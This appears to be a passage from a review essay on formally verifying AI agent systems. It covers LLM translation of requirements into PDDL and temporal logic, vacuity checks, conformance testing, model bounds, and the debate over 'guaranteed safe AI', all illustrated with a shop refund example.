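| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |

On its first attempt, GPT-4.1 mini did no better than GPT-4o had, so the new sample is probably not much easier. The review's figure is therefore out of date for leading models on this benchmark. The samples are small, though, and 60 correct answers out of 60 are compatible with an error rate of almost 5%.

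Benchmark descriptions are also tidier than what people write. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 informal goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Forty-five of the goals could not be expressed in the domain provided, but each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of them.

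A shop could have the same problem if it wanted to verify "no more than one refund per complaint" but its model contained orders and no complaints. A translator might substitute orders without flagging the change, and the checker would then verify a different rule.

These tests also supply the domain file, but for a new system someone has to write it. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark that withholds what each action requires and changes, so the language model has to infer it. In the shop example, the language model would have to infer what the refund tool does to the record.

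### From English to temporal logic

The properties in this subject are closer to temporal formulas than to planning goals. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from existing software documents, five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. All the models were right every time on two requirements, but on another they were right only 17% of the time.

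That requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. For a similar rule, "agents may issue refunds except during a fraud review", the models' typical mistake would look like this:

G(no fraud review → refunds are permitted)

The formula allows an agent to pay during a fraud review, because it restricts nothing while a review is under way. The shop needs G(fraud review → no payment). Of the 450 formulas, 23 could be true even when the system had broken the requirement. People make such mistakes too. In the agent specification discussed earlier, the formula for property 15 is weaker than its description.

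Using another language model is not a reliable way to check the translation. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 verdicts from their model critic and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 faithful ones. Aruta and colleagues found that the strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges of strategic formulas, because they rejected correct answers that differed from the reference only in wording.

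A person can check a translation more easily in pieces. The tool NL2Spec pairs each phrase of a requirement with its part of the formula, so the user can correct one part at a time. Dantas and colleagues cite accuracies from 44.4% to 86.1% for NL2Spec, depending on how it resolves ambiguity. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) has a language model break each requirement into a tree that follows the structure of LTL.

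The shop can also test the formula on executions whose verdict it already knows. For example, a run with a payment during a fraud review should violate the rule. If the formula accepts that run, the formula is wrong, and people who can't read logic can still spot the error.

### A trigger that never occurs

A model can also satisfy a correct formula trivially. In *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi give the example AG(req → AF grant), which is true if no request ever occurs. The same is true of the response properties in the agent specification. Kupferman and Vardi call this vacuous satisfaction.

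More generally, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. A tool can test for this by replacing that part and checking again. Replacing AF grant with "false" gives AG(req → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If this version also passes, the first result was vacuous. The tool can run the same test by checking the one-path property EF req, which a single execution containing a request is enough to prove.

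Suppose the shop requires that any attempt to pay an order marked "refunded" eventually leads to a rejection. If the model marks refunded orders "paid" instead, no such attempt ever occurs, so the formula for this requirement passes. A one-path check for whether such an attempt can occur fails and exposes the mismatch.

Vacuous results are common enough to justify a routine check. Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

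*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 formal access rules applied to nothing. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers", although all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. A test that deliberately replaced the system's own names with everyday words from the policy produced six more such rules. All six passed the soundness check, which looked only for rules that denied too much. The paper's remedy is to require every rule to cover at least one possible request.

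Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that agent software has no equivalent for its hand-written checks. For example, a check that accepts a patch when no test fails will also accept it when no test has run. Requiring a minimum number of completed tests would prevent this.

### A tool missing from the model

Suppose the shop's model contains the refund tool, but the real agents can also reach the payment service through shell commands. AG(payments ≤ 1) may then hold in the model but not in the real shop. A vacuity check will not detect this, because the agents in the model do make payments.

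Conformance testing compares the model with recorded runs of the real system. Engineers log the system's steps and use a checker to test whether the model can take them in the same order. The model has no step for a payment made through the shell, so the comparison fails there and the engineers learn what to add. A log containing a full set of retries would also expose the repairs in TraceFix that simplified retries in the model but not in the task.

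Language models can now help write the model and compare it with the real system. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that read a system's code, documents and tests and write a TLA+ model of it. Because the generated model may be wrong, it then goes through conformance checking and repair. An earlier benchmark, *SysMoBench* (2025), scores AI-written models of 11 real systems and components partly on conformance. These range from the distributed database Etcd to the locks in an operating system. Language models of the time did well on small components such as a single lock.

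Recorded runs can reveal behavior that a model leaves out, but they can't prove the model is complete. If the model omits shell commands and no agent used the shell while the engineers were logging, the logs won't reveal the omission. Restricting the real system can make such an omission harmless. If the payment service accepts only a credential that the refund tool alone holds, shell commands can't make payments, so omitting them doesn't affect verification of the payment property.

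### A bound too small to contain the fault

A model may include every tool and still cover too few steps, agents or orders. Suppose the payment service rejects duplicates by keeping a list of the last 1,000 orders it paid. An engineer checks a model with ten orders and finds that no order is paid twice. In real use, the service pays one order and then 1,000 others, and the first drops off the list. If an agent then retries the first order, the service pays it again. The shortest counterexample contains 1,002 payments, so the ten-order model cannot include it.

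Reducing the service's memory in the model to three orders would expose this fault, as long as the model has at least four orders, but raising the limit from ten orders to 50 would not. The service pays orders 1, 2, 3 and 4, drops order 1 from its memory, and pays it again at the fifth payment. When engineers shrink a model, they should also shrink the system's internal limits enough that the workload exceeds them.

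A proof that covers any number of orders does not require choosing a bound. The natural invariant is that the service's memory contains every order it has paid. A payment made when the memory is full breaks this invariant because the new order replaces the oldest one, so the proof fails whether the memory holds three orders or a million. If the service keeps every order permanently, and checks and records each payment in one step, the proof succeeds for any number of orders and agents.

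### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. In its approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can omit the rest. Where feasible, it should allow more possibilities than the real world does, so that a safety result for the model also holds in reality.

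In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argued that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly said that specifying biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured verified software but did not think it could replace work on AI safety.

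Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simple forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Engineers routinely use LTL model checking, which is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard in the worst case, so NP-completeness alone is a weak objection. Dickson's point about missing knowledge is more serious, because faster computers don't supply that knowledge.

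Allowing extra possibilities in the world model only partly answers Dickson. It works for the refund system, as in the earlier proof that allowed any valid reply from the language model. In biology, a model that allowed every effect science cannot rule out would still give a sound guarantee, but almost no action would be provably safe, so the system could do very little.

One proponent replied under Dickson's post that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. The halting problem means that no algorithm can verify every program, but engineers can choose programs that are easy to verify. The proponent also anticipated AI that could prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Another commenter, a strong supporter of software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

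The forecast about theorem proving was right, as the machine-written concurrency proofs described earlier illustrate. Making proofs easier to write helps wherever people design the rules, but it doesn't supply missing facts about cells or human behaviour, so it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection.

The systems researchers have since built for agents mostly follow the proponent's advice to design for verification. Agent-C has a small version of all three components: a record of tool calls and their data, a set of rules, and a solver. With such components, the shop can guarantee that the payment service pays each order at most once, because software controls every step. It can't guarantee in the same way that each refund was deserved. The model can include a field for "arrived damaged", but a proof about the software can't establish whether the customer filled it in truthfully.
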